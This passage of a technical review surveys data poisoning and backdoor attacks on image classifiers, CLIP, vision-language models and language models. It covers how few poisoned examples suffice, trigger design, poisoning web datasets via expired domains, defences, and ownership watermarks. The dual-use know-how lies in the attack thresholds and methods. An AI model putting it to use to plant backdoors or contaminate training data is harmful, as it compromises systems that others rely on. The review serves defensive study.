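A simple linear model illustrates what happens when only a few images carry the pattern. Suppose k of n training images carry a pattern of size s in one coordinate. In that coordinate, all n images also have noise with mean zero and variance v. Other features, whose weights stay fixed, partly predict the labels and leave an average error of r on the k marked images. The only unknown is b, the weight on the pattern's coordinate.

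Write zᵢ for the value of that coordinate in image i and eᵢ for the error that the other features leave there. Least squares chooses b to minimise the sum of (eᵢ − b·zᵢ)², which gives

b = Σ eᵢzᵢ / Σ zᵢ²

In the numerator, each marked image contributes about r·s, and the noise averages out if it is unrelated to the errors. The numerator is therefore about k·r·s. The denominator is about k·s² + n·v, because the pattern adds s² on k images and the noise adds v on all of them. Dividing both by n, and writing g for k/n, the contamination rate as a share of the full training set, gives

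b = g·r·s / (g·s² + v)

Adding the pattern to a new image changes the output by b·s, which is

effect = r × q, where q = g·s² / (g·s² + v)

The factor q, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the remaining error that the network corrects using the pattern. It depends on how the pattern's total strength in the training set compares with the total noise in the same coordinate. The next table gives q for three marked images among 60,000, with s = 1. The last two columns assume that the correct output for the target class is 1. For an image with a false label, the other features give 0.05, so r is 0.95. For an image with a true label, they give 0.9, so r is 0.1.

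| Standard deviation of the noise | q | Effect with a false label (r = 0.95) | Effect with a true label (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

A classifier can learn a distinctive pattern from very few images, so even rare contamination can affect it. If the feature the pattern changes is almost constant in the rest of the training set, as in the corner of a scanned digit where the pixels are nearly always black, three images in 60,000 produce almost the full effect. If that feature varies a lot, the same three images have practically no effect.

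Spreading a pattern over many pixels also makes it more distinctive. If the noise in each pixel is independent, s² is the sum of the squared strengths of the individual pixels. In the last row of the table, a pattern of size 1 in all 784 pixels of a small digit image would raise q from 0.005 to about 0.8. In real images, the noise in neighbouring pixels is not independent, so the gain is usually smaller.

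The labels matter as much as the noise. A false label conflicts with the image's content and leaves a large error for the pattern to correct, whereas a true label leaves less because the content already accounts for most of the output. In this example, the false label makes the trigger 9.5 times as effective, which is consistent with NIST's observation that clean-label poisoning typically requires more images.

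The comparison makes true labels look safer than they are, because a real network learns the content and the pattern together. Early in training, r is large for every image, and a pattern that the network learns quickly can remove some of the error that learning the content would have removed later. Images that are hard to recognise, perhaps including plain cartons, also leave a larger error for a watermark to correct.

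The model also shows why a rare pattern barely affects clean accuracy. On an unmarked image, the weight b acts only on the noise. In the first row of the table, with a false label, this noise changes the output with a standard deviation of about 0.0009, while the pattern adds 0.93 when present.

### A fuller linear analysis

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, solved a more complete linear model in which training sets all the weights together. It has two classes, each with its own true feature and random variation, and a share γ of one class also carries a pattern. When γ is small, their equations give the same product r × q, with g equal to γ/2 because the class is half of the data. Their version also gives a value for r, which grows with the noise in the true feature. (Their printed formula for the effect has the size of the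 pattern in places where the equations behind it require the size of the true feature.)

Yang and colleagues describe the result as a phase transition at zero contamination, meaning that the effect of the pattern rises steeply as soon as γ exceeds zero, if the pattern is strong relative to the noise. According to the formula for q, the effect reaches half its maximum when g equals v/s², which is one image in a million for a noise level of 0.001 and one in a hundred for 0.1. The curve is smooth for any positive amount of noise, so the rise is not a true jump, though it may look like one to an experimenter who adds whole images one at a time.

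They do not claim that the analysis carries over to neural networks, but their experiments agree with it in several ways. In three datasets of small images, they added fixed patterns to a few training images of one class. Altering as few as one to three images could produce a measurable effect. Random patterns covering the whole image generally had more effect than small local ones, as the formula predicts. Clean accuracy hardly changed, staying between 97.6% and 98.3% for all the models trained on handwritten digits.

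The formula differs most from a deep network in that it uses a fixed coordinate, while the network can learn new ones. Individual pixels vary so much across photographs that q would be tiny for a small patch. But a deep network can build features, such as a detector for one arrangement of coloured pixels, that stay near zero on almost every ordinary image. A small patch may therefore be much more distinctive in the network's representation than in the raw pixels.

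### Prevention during training

The formula suggests two ways to weaken a rare pattern. One is to add random noise to the training images, which increases v. The other is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of strength c, the factor becomes

q = g·s² / (g·s² + v + c)

For the three marked images with a noise level of 0.001, a penalty of c = 0.001 reduces q from 0.98 to about 0.05. Adding input noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces it to about 0.005.

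Both measures also affect the real features. Input noise makes them harder to recognise, and in the linear model of Yang and colleagues it lowered accuracy both with and without the pattern. Weight decay shrinks the weights on real features too, which leaves a larger error r for the pattern to correct. The formula applies to any rare feature, so a penalty strong enough to suppress a pattern found in three pictures would equally suppress a genuine detail that appears in only three pictures and identifies the class.

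Yang and colleagues found that well-chosen amounts of weight decay or input noise weakened the shortcut in neural networks without much loss of accuracy on clean images, though neither method removed it completely. Their main test used pictures of clothing with a small added pattern and averaged results over models trained with 1 to 100 marked images. Results on digits and CIFAR-10 were similar. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, could not weaken the shortcut without also lowering accuracy.

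*Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample* reports a similar result for a feature that occurs only once, such as a letter or name written on a single picture. Networks often memorised the feature early in training, and regularisation (methods such as weight decay) did not eliminate this. Differential privacy would provide a guarantee, as Yang and colleagues note, because it limits how much any small group of examples can change the trained model. However, the noise it adds during training can reduce accuracy, and the protection weakens as the number of marked images grows.

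Common patterns require different methods. Deng and colleagues begin training with a small subset in which the misleading feature appears equally often with each label, then gradually add the rest of the data. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from about 73% to 90%. The method requires knowing in advance which images have the feature and having enough images that break the pattern to build the balanced subset.

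Using a large learning rate, which makes each training step larger, requires no such knowledge. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that it made several kinds of network rely less on shortcuts. One of their datasets consisted of coloured digits, with the colour matching the digit in 97.5% of the training images. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable.

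The last row of the earlier table shows the mechanism that Barsbey and colleagues propose. Large steps quickly increase the size of the logits, so a network that relies on the shortcut becomes extremely confident, even when it misclassifies the exceptions. At 99.9% confidence, exceptions that make up 1% of the data account for 91% of the total contribution, and the resulting steps work against the shortcut. With small steps, the network is more likely to keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. In support of this, they found that accuracy on the balanced test images closely tracked the peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training.

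Large learning rates matched or outperformed weight decay and the other tested settings in accuracy, use of the true features and how far the network could be compressed. Adding weight decay sometimes helped further. The evidence from ordinary collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is less direct because nobody knows exactly which shortcuts they contain. Networks trained on these collections with larger learning rates were more accurate and seemed to use object outlines more.

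This mechanism works only if some training images contradict the shortcut, as 2.5% of them did in the coloured digits. In a typical backdoor attack, every training image with the trigger has the target label, so confidence in the trigger never leads to a mistake during training. The same is true of a watermark that appears only on cartons. A large learning rate should therefore be much less useful against a carefully planted trigger than against a correlation that the data sometimes contradicts.

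### Where a trained network holds the pattern

In a simple network, the weights show the effect of a pattern. Yang and colleagues trained a fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights, on images of digits, varying how many had a pattern in the top left corner. Without marked images, the corner pixels had little weight. Their weights increased as the number of marked images rose to 10, 100 and 2,000.

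Deeper networks combine the pixels many times, so the weights no longer resemble the pattern. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for a direction in the activations instead. A vision transformer keeps a vector for each patch of the image and an extra one, the class token, from which it makes its prediction. Each layer adds to these vectors. A feature such as "the trigger is present" can correspond to a direction in the space of these vectors, even if no single neuron represents it.

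The researchers already knew the triggers. They ran each network on pairs of images that were identical except for the trigger, subtracted the activations of the clean image from those of the triggered one, and averaged the differences. To test whether the resulting direction causes the behaviour of the backdoor, they added it to the activations of clean images and subtracted it from those of triggered images. They also removed it from the weights, replacing each table W that writes to the vectors with

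W − u·uᵀ·W

where u is the direction scaled to length 1. After this change, those tables can no longer add anything along u.

The results are averages over 33 poisoned networks whose original attack success rate was at least 90%. Adding the direction to all the vectors made the networks classify 93.7% of clean images as the target class, compared with 67.6% when the researchers added it only to the class token. For triggered images, subtracting the direction from all the vectors raised the share classified correctly from 2.1% to 53.8%, while subtracting it only from the class token raised the share to 21.3%. Removing the direction from the weights reduced the attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

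The strongest evidence comes from removing a single direction from the weights. This reduced the attack success rate to below 5% in every case except an attack on CIFAR-100 that blends a faint picture into the whole image. The small loss of clean accuracy suggests that the direction has little other use. Adding the average difference to all the vectors in an early layer is a much broader change. For a fixed trigger, it is almost the same as pasting the trigger onto the image, so it is unsurprising that this activates the backdoor.

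The type of trigger affects the layer at which the information appears. With small fixed patches, it reached the class token late, typically with a sharp increase over two or three layers. It arrived earlier with triggers that slightly alter the whole image, for example by warping it. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest this is because the network can detect such small changes separately in each patch of the image, while a fixed pattern requires different detectors in different positions. For a given attack, the layers were similar across datasets and contamination rates, so the location seems to depend more on the trigger than on the rest of the data.

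Researchers also made tiny adversarial changes to triggered images, optimised to alter the classifier's prediction. For about 20% to 50% of the images, the prediction returned to the original class. In the later layers, these changes moved the activations roughly opposite to the trigger direction. The optimisation had not used that direction, so this is independent evidence that the backdoor depends on it.

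All of these networks learned from dirty-label poisoning of at least 1% of the full training set. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether a trigger learned from a handful of images, or from correctly labelled ones, has an equally clear direction. It also doesn't show how to find the direction when the trigger is unknown.

Memorised exceptions can be much more localised within the network. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons is critical for them. Disturbing those neurons substantially reduced accuracy on the exceptions but hardly changed accuracy on the majority. If a network has fitted particular images through a few fragile connections, that could explain why it can classify almost all of its training exceptions correctly and still fail on new ones. The paper also found that preventing this memorisation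 during training significantly affected performance on the exceptions.

The critical neurons can be far from the output. Maini and colleagues found in 2023 that memorisation can occur at any depth, although *FairDropout* (2025) reports in its review that early studies placed it mainly in the later layers. A search or repair confined to the last few layers could therefore miss part of what a network has memorised.

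## How many contaminated images it takes

A single contaminated image can measurably change a classifier, yet some deliberate attacks fail with hundreds. Much of this difference comes from what researchers count as an effect. Raising the probability of a class by a tenth takes far less contamination than changing the predicted class of almost every image. The rest comes from differences in the pattern, the labels and the way the network learns.

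### Between one and 5,000 marked images

Yang and colleagues tested the low end of the range on three datasets: MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (60,000 of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs). They added a fixed pattern to some of the training images in a target class and kept the true labels. They marked between 1 and 5,000 images on the first two datasets and between 1 and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. For each measurement they trained five networks from different random starting points, and they ran the experiment with two target classes per dataset.

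The experiments used seven patterns. Three were small and local, and three covered the whole image with random pixel values up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1, where 1 is full brightness. The seventh, used only on MNIST, resembled the stroke of a handwritten "1", while the target class was "0".

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues defined a spurious score:

spurious score = share of test images x for which f_c(x′) − f_c(x) > ε

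Here x′ is the image x with the pattern added, f_c is the probability the network gives to the target class, and ε is 1 divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for these datasets.

A network can score high without misclassifying images, because a rise in the target class's probability from 3% to 15% counts as much as a rise from 3% to 99%, even though the smaller rise usually leaves the predicted label unchanged. Images of the target class can rarely count, because their probability is usually too high to rise by another 10 percentage points, so the score cannot go much above 90% on a balanced test set with ten classes.

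With the strongest random pattern, increasing the number of marked images from zero to three significantly raised the score in all six combinations of dataset and target class. In some cases one image out of 60,000 was enough. The networks also learned the stroke pattern, although it looks like the content of another class. On CIFAR-10, the networks learned the pattern even though the training procedure randomly shifted it along with the images.

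It took more contaminated images to change the predicted labels than to change the probabilities. Yang and colleagues added the pattern to every test image outside the target class and measured how many the networks still classified correctly. The strong random patterns disturbed the picture enough to lower this accuracy even for networks trained without any marked images. Accuracy fell further once about 10 to 100 training images had the pattern, roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set. (The paper prints 0.001% to 0.01%, which does not match its own counts.) Any wrong answer lowers accuracy, whether or not it is the target class, so this measure is not an attack success rate.

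Accuracy on unmarked images was a poor indicator of contamination. Across all the patterns and numbers of marked images, it averaged 89.0% on Fashion-MNIST, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and 88.6% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.3. When few images were marked, a program that guesses whether an image was in the training set generally did better on marked images than on others, which suggests that the networks had partly memorised the marked ones.

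The researchers then replaced the artificial patterns with natural backgrounds from NICO++, a collection of photographs labeled by object and context, such as autumn or water. They removed all images with one context from the training set, put back a few that showed a single target class in that context, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They counted how many test images of other objects in that context the network assigned to the target class.

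Ten images had a statistically significant effect in five of nine trials. They made up about 0.03% of the training images left after setting aside the test split and removing other images that showed the context. The effect was on predicted labels, which is stronger evidence of harm than a raised score. But the design made the shortcut easier to learn, because no other training image showed the context. In an ordinary collection, many classes appear in autumn scenes, and those images would weaken the association.

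### Poisoning with false labels

An attacker who can choose the labels has an easier task. Gu and colleagues first demonstrated their attack on MNIST, with a single bright pixel or a small group of pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks gave the false label to at least 99.9% of triggered images. In a more complicated version, the trigger made the network answer with the next digit up on more than 99% of images, so the network must have combined the trigger with the digit it recognised.

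The attack still succeeded when marked images made up only 10% of the training set. A backdoor may need far fewer, although 10% is often taken as the requirement. The linear account in the previous section implies that a much smaller number would be enough, because the corner is dark in every clean MNIST image.

Gu and colleagues also poisoned a system that finds and classifies American street signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. They labeled stop signs that carried a trigger as speed-limit signs.

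| Trigger | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The average accuracy would reassure most buyers, particularly with the yellow square or the flower. But accuracy on the target class fell by 4 to 12 points, so a buyer who compared each class against a reference network might have noticed something wrong. Each row describes a single network, so it is unclear how general this pattern is.

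Another version of the attack gave signs with the trigger a random wrong label. The yellow square alone lowered an unpoisoned network's accuracy from 90% to 82%, while the poisoned network's accuracy fell to 1.3%. Guessing among three classes would give about 33%, so the poisoned network's wrong answers depended on recognising the signs. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow note on it, and a poisoned network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

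An attack can succeed with a much smaller share of contaminated images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked face recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images. The attacker knew neither the network nor the rest of the training data. About 50 poisoned images, or 0.008% of the set, were enough for a success rate above 90%, using patterns that people would hardly notice in the training images. Some of the attacks also worked in front of a camera, with a pair of reading glasses as the trigger.

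Five images were enough for a narrower attack that aimed to make the system misidentify only close variants of one picture. The network has to learn only one exception in this case, whereas a pattern has to override the content of many different faces.

### Poisoning with true labels

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, left all the labels correct. On MNIST, they altered 20%, 30% or 40% of the images of one target digit, making the background gradually brighter from left to right by up to 30 of the 255 grey levels. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, so they altered about 1,200 to 2,400 images, or 2% to 4% of the training set.

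Accuracy on clean images stayed above 97%, but the attack success rate varied between 23% and 99%. The success rate depended on the target digit, the number of marked images and the strength of the gradient in the test images, which the attacker could raise to 80 grey levels. With "4" as the target and the gradient at its training strength, the success rate rose from 23% to 67% when the marked share of the class rose from 20% to 30%. Below 20%, the attack quickly weakened.

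On German traffic signs, researchers added a faint wave pattern to 20% of the images in one class, about 200 of the 16,000 images overall. The attack's average success rate ranged from 26% to 93%, but these averages include only the seven most vulnerable classes and would be lower across all classes. Strengthening the pattern helped more than marking a larger share of the class, which made little difference.

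Barni and colleagues say that an attacker who keeps the true labels must mark ten times the share of images that an attacker using false labels would, and they cite an earlier false-label attack that needed 1% to 4%. But their own attack, which kept the true labels, needed only 2% to 4% of the full training set.

The reason an attack with true labels would need more contaminated images is clearer than how many more it would need. As in the linear model, a true label leaves the pattern less error to correct. Barni and colleagues point out that if the attacker marked every image in the class, the network might treat the pattern as necessary for the class and fail on unmarked images, which would expose the attack.

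Yang and colleagues also used true labels, but found an effect with one to three images. Their score counts shifts in probability, which partly explains the apparent conflict with these results. Pattern strength also matters, since their strongest random pattern reaches full brightness, while the gradient reaches about 12% of it. The total squared strength, which determines the effect in the linear model, differs by a factor of about 70.

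An attacker can also make the images harder to classify by their content, so that the network is more likely to rely on an added patch. Turner and colleagues did this in 2018 by slightly distorting the images before adding a small patch. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), using 500 poisoned images, which is 1% of the training set and 10% of one class. It succeeded in 86 of 100 trials.

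The researchers then changed one feature of the experiment at a time:

| Change to the experiment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Patch of 5 by 5 pixels instead of 3 by 3 | 97% |
| A more common network, ResNet-18 | 80% |
| Distortion limited to half the strength | 10% |
| A patch with a different design | 2% |
| Standard training, including random crops and flips | 1% |

Every row has the same number of poisoned images. Random crops and flips probably weaken the attack by moving the patch or cutting it off, so the network rarely sees it in the corner where it appears during testing. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang and colleagues, networks learned the attack patterns despite random shifts, perhaps because some of the patterns covered the whole image. An attacker who anticipated the training procedure could choose a different patch, so the 1% doesn't guarantee safety, but it does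 show that a success rate from one laboratory may not hold under slightly different training.

The attack failed even more clearly in another test from the same paper. The researchers fixed the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-100 and trained only a new output layer, on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Even with 250 poisoned images, enough to mark an entire class, the attack succeeded in 1% of trials. The distortions and the patch were faint in this test, and the fixed layers could not learn new features to detect them.

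### Captioned images from the web

Models such as CLIP train on captioned images that usually come from the web without human review. An attacker cannot set a class label for these images, but can choose what the captions of the poisoned ones describe. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested how well this attack works on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million image-caption pairs.

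The simplest attack Carlini and Terzis tested uses no trigger and aims to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. They added copies of the picture to the training data with captions that described something else. With three of these poisoned image-caption pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, about 40% of the models assigned the picture to the class the attacker had chosen from ImageNet's 1,000. In a dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded in about 20% of the models.

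A backdoor that works on any image took more poisoned pairs. Its trigger was a small checkerboard covering about 0.5% of the picture. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on clean images. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) reported in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that attackers can reach a success rate close to 100% by poisoning the same share of the data. They also found an accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions itself, which a popular public model had learned.

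With 75 poisoned images, the models learned a patch that was always in the same corner, but not one placed at random. Above about 300 images, random placement worked much better. A fixed position seems to make the patch easier to learn from few examples, while varied positions seem to teach the model to recognise it anywhere if there are enough examples.

Larger models were more vulnerable. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. Yang and colleagues did not find a consistent effect of size in their classifiers, so size may matter only for models that learn from captions, or for very small models.

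For newer models that answer questions about images, how much of the image the trigger covers seems to matter a great deal. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) retrained LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this kind, on about 20,000 examples, about 1% of which taught it to refuse to answer whenever a trigger was present. A picture blended into the whole image caused a refusal 97% of the time, while a small patch never did. When the poisoned share was 5%, the patch worked 99% of the time.

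### Getting images into a web dataset

Few attackers can edit a training set directly, so the number of images they can place in it matters as much as the number they need. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. One website could thus contaminate a noticeable share of a class, but in a dataset with 1,000 equally large classes, 10% of one class is only 0.01% of the whole. This is well below the rates in most studies of poisoned classifiers, though Carlini and Terzis backdoored CLIP at that rate.

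In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described a more direct way to contaminate a dataset. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, so anyone who buys those domains can change what later users download. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60. This is about 40,000 images, far more than the 300 in the CLIP experiment.

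The main remedy is for the publisher to list a checksum for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. A common download tool, img2dataset, can check files against these codes, but the check is optional. It also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing by a website, and doesn't catch images that were already contaminated when the publisher made the list.

### Number or share

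To test whether an attack's success depends only on the share of contaminated images, Schwarzschild and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. They compared the attack of Turner and colleagues with convex polytope, an attack that has no trigger and is designed to make the network misclassify a single chosen image.

| Poisoned images | Training images | Success of Turner and colleagues' attack | Success of convex polytope |
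|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 6% | 100% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 10% | 88% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4% | 82% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 30% | 55% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 92% | 26% |

The share of poisoned images does not determine whether an attack succeeds. Neither does their number, because the convex polytope attack became weaker as the number of poisoned images grew a hundredfold. The clean data grew equally fast, however, and may have diluted their effect. The two attacks also involve different kinds of training. In the backdoor experiment the networks were trained from scratch, so those given only a few hundred or a few thousand images may have learned too little to pick up any subtle pattern.

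A better test is to keep the number of poisoned images fixed and vary the amount of clean data. Carlini and Terzis did this with CLIP. To save computation, they measured the similarity between the model's representations of different triggered images, which closely tracks the chance that the model gives them the same class. With 300 poisoned images, the effect was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million images, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, it stayed strong in datasets of up to a million images and weakened at 2 and 3 million.

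The results fit two explanations. The effect may depend on the number of poisoned images rather than their share of the data, at least above some minimum. It may also depend on the share alone, if it reaches its maximum at a very low share and then levels off. The 75 images became less effective somewhere between 0.0075% and 0.004% of the data, but the 300 images were never tested below 0.01%. Testing 300 poisoned images among 8 million would help to separate the explanations. The linear model predicts this kind of plateau, with a decline once the clean data contain enough variation to hide the pattern.

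The attacks on a single picture do not settle whether success depends on the number of contaminated pairs or on their share of the dataset. Three pairs in 3 million and 15 in 15 million are the same share, but the attack succeeded 40% of the time with three pairs and 20% with 15. The two datasets differ, however, and with 32 models for each result, the gap could be chance.

Language models provide stronger evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. In every model, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor that made the output unintelligible, while 100 did not. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues retrained a language model 161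 times, trying to make it add a hidden command when the date reached a certain year. No backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and results near the threshold depended on the random seed, with success rates between 23% and 99.7% in four otherwise identical runs. Applying the same rule to image classifiers is an inference, since the type of data, model size and planted behaviour all differ.

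The number and the proportion of contaminated images probably both matter, but at different points. A network needs enough examples to learn to recognise the pattern, which suggests a minimum number that depends on the pattern, the labels and the training procedure. Once it has enough, adding clean images does little to weaken the backdoor until they outnumber the marked ones by a very large factor, because no clean image shows the trigger with a different label. A developer who doubles the clean data should therefore not expect to halve the risk, and a contamination rate of 0.01% is not reassuring unless the developer also knows the size of the dataset.

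The table gives each share as a percentage of the full training set.

| Study | Data | Contaminated examples | Share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 | 1–3, true labels | 0.002–0.006% | Higher spurious score with a strong, whole-image pattern |
| Yang and colleagues | NICO++ | 10, true labels | About 0.03% | Significant change in predictions in 5 of 9 trials |
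| Gu and colleagues | MNIST | About 6,000, false labels | 10% | Attack succeeds |
| *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* | About 600,000 faces | About 50, false labels | 0.008% | Over 90% success |
| Barni and colleagues | MNIST | 1,200–2,400, true labels | 2–4% | 23–99% success |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 500, true labels | 1% | 86% success, or 1% with standard training |
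| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million captioned images | 3, false captions | 0.0001% | One chosen image misclassified by 40% of models |
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million captioned images | 300, false captions | 0.01% | 50% success on any image with the trigger |
| *BackdoorVLM* | About 20,000 image dialogues | About 200 or 1,000 | 1% or 5% | Small patch: 0% success at 1%, 99% at 5% |
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | Text | 250 | Varies with model size | Backdoor in every model tested |
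| Pallakonda and colleagues | Text | 750 or more | Up to 80% | No backdoor below 750, common from about 1,000 |

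## Marks that data owners add so that training leaves evidence

A small share of marked images can measurably change a classifier, so the owner of an image collection can deliberately contaminate it with marked images before publishing. If a company later trains a model on the collection without permission, the model should respond to the mark, and the owner can test for that response. This method is called dataset ownership verification. The owner needs only an effect that is very unlikely to arise by chance and, unlike an attacker, does not have to change any predictions.

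### Radioactive data

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, placed the mark in the representation. For each class, the owner draws a random direction u of length 1 in the space of representations and keeps it secret. A network that the owner has already trained computes the representation φ(x) of each image x to be marked. An optimiser then adjusts the pixels to produce a marked image x̃ that minimises

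−(φ(x̃) − φ(x))·u + λ₁‖x̃ − x‖ + λ₂‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖

The first term rewards a shift of the representation along u. The other two penalise changes to the pixels and to the representation as a whole, with weights λ₁ and λ₂. The pixel changes are nearly invisible, and the labels stay correct.

The output layer has a weight vector w for each class. Each training step adds to w a fraction of the representation of every image in that class, with a larger fraction for images that the network still gets wrong. If the representation of a marked image is φ(x) + αu, where u is the secret direction and α is the strength of the mark, the step also adds some of u. Over many steps, w tilts towards u. As expected, the tilt was greater in classes that were harder for the network to learn.

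To test a model, the owner computes the cosine between w and u, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the model was trained without the marked images, u is a random direction relative to w. In d dimensions, the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. ResNet-18 has d = 512, so the standard deviation is about 0.044. A cosine of at least 0.2, about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, has a probability of about 3 in a million. This calculation holds whatever the unrelated model has learned, because the owner drew u at random.

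Fisher's method combines the p-values from k classes by summing −2 ln p and comparing the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Weak alignments in many classes can therefore add up to strong evidence. Over 1,000 classes, the average cosine for an unrelated model has a standard deviation of 0.0014, so an average of 0.01 would be about seven standard deviations above zero.

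A network trained from scratch represents images in its own coordinates, so the owner can't compare its class vectors with u directly. The owner uses unmarked images to fit a linear map from the suspect network's representation to the marking network's, then applies that map to the class vectors. This requires the suspect network's weights. An owner who has only the network's output probabilities can train a copy to imitate them and test the copy.

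The table gives the probability that an unrelated model would show an alignment this strong. The marking network was a ResNet-18, and the suspect networks were trained from scratch on ImageNet.

| Share of full training set marked | ResNet-50, weights available | VGG-16, weights available | ResNet-18, copy trained on its outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻⁷ | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| 2% | 10⁻¹² | 0.00003 | 0.0009 |
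| 5% | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10% | 10⁻¹³¹ | 10⁻³³ | 10⁻³⁴ |

Two public networks trained without the marks gave unremarkable values of 15% and 51%. Marking 1% of the images had no noticeable effect on a ResNet-18's accuracy.

A simpler test, which doesn't need the model's weights, compares the model's loss on marked images with its loss on the originals. It worked only when at least 20% of the training set was marked, and at 20% the difference was still close to zero. Nobody tried to remove the mark in any of these experiments. Sablayrolles and colleagues acknowledge that analyzing the representation would probably reveal the secret directions.

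### Later tests on smaller collections

Tekgul and Asokan (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings*, repeated the tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and subsets of CIFAR-100, marking 10% or 20% of the images. The weight test worked on both full datasets but failed on subsets with 10 or 30 classes and 500 images per class. With fewer classes, Fisher's method has fewer p-values to combine, which probably explains part of the failure.

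Fitting the linear map on marked images gave much stronger results. For CIFAR-100 with 10% of images marked, the reported probability fell from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷². This figure is hard to trust because the marking network's representations of those images contain the secret directions. The map is therefore no longer independent of these directions, and an unrelated model could appear aligned with them. Three networks trained on unmarked CIFAR-10 gave no significant result, which is reassuring, but three networks are far too few to support a probability of 10⁻⁷².

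The loss comparison succeeded in all ten settings, including those where the weight test failed. The training set contained the marked versions but not the originals, and networks may memorise small collections more thoroughly. The test does not estimate how likely a false accusation is. Tekgul and Asokan also point out that a company with the full collection could recognise the owner's queries and answer them at random.

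### Looking for a planted backdoor

An owner can also plant an ordinary backdoor and check whether the suspect model responds to the trigger. In *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) added a trigger to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and in a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and falsely labeled those images as a target class. To test a model, they took 100 images from other classes and compared the probability it gave the target class with and without the trigger. They used a paired t-test to assess whether the trigger raised that probability by more than 0.2 on average.

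In models trained on the marked data, the probability rose by 0.72 to 0.99. It hardly changed in models trained on clean data or in marked models tested with the wrong trigger. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 2 points. The test also worked with predicted labels alone, though less convincingly.

The backdoor doesn't have to be reliable. Li, Zhu and colleagues prove that the test succeeds if

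√(m − 1) · (W − β − τ) > t · √(W − W²)

where m is the number of test images, W the attack success rate, β an upper limit on the target class's probability without the trigger, τ the required rise and t the critical value of the t-distribution. With 100 images, β = 0.05, τ = 0.2 and a 5% significance level, a success rate of about 33% is enough.

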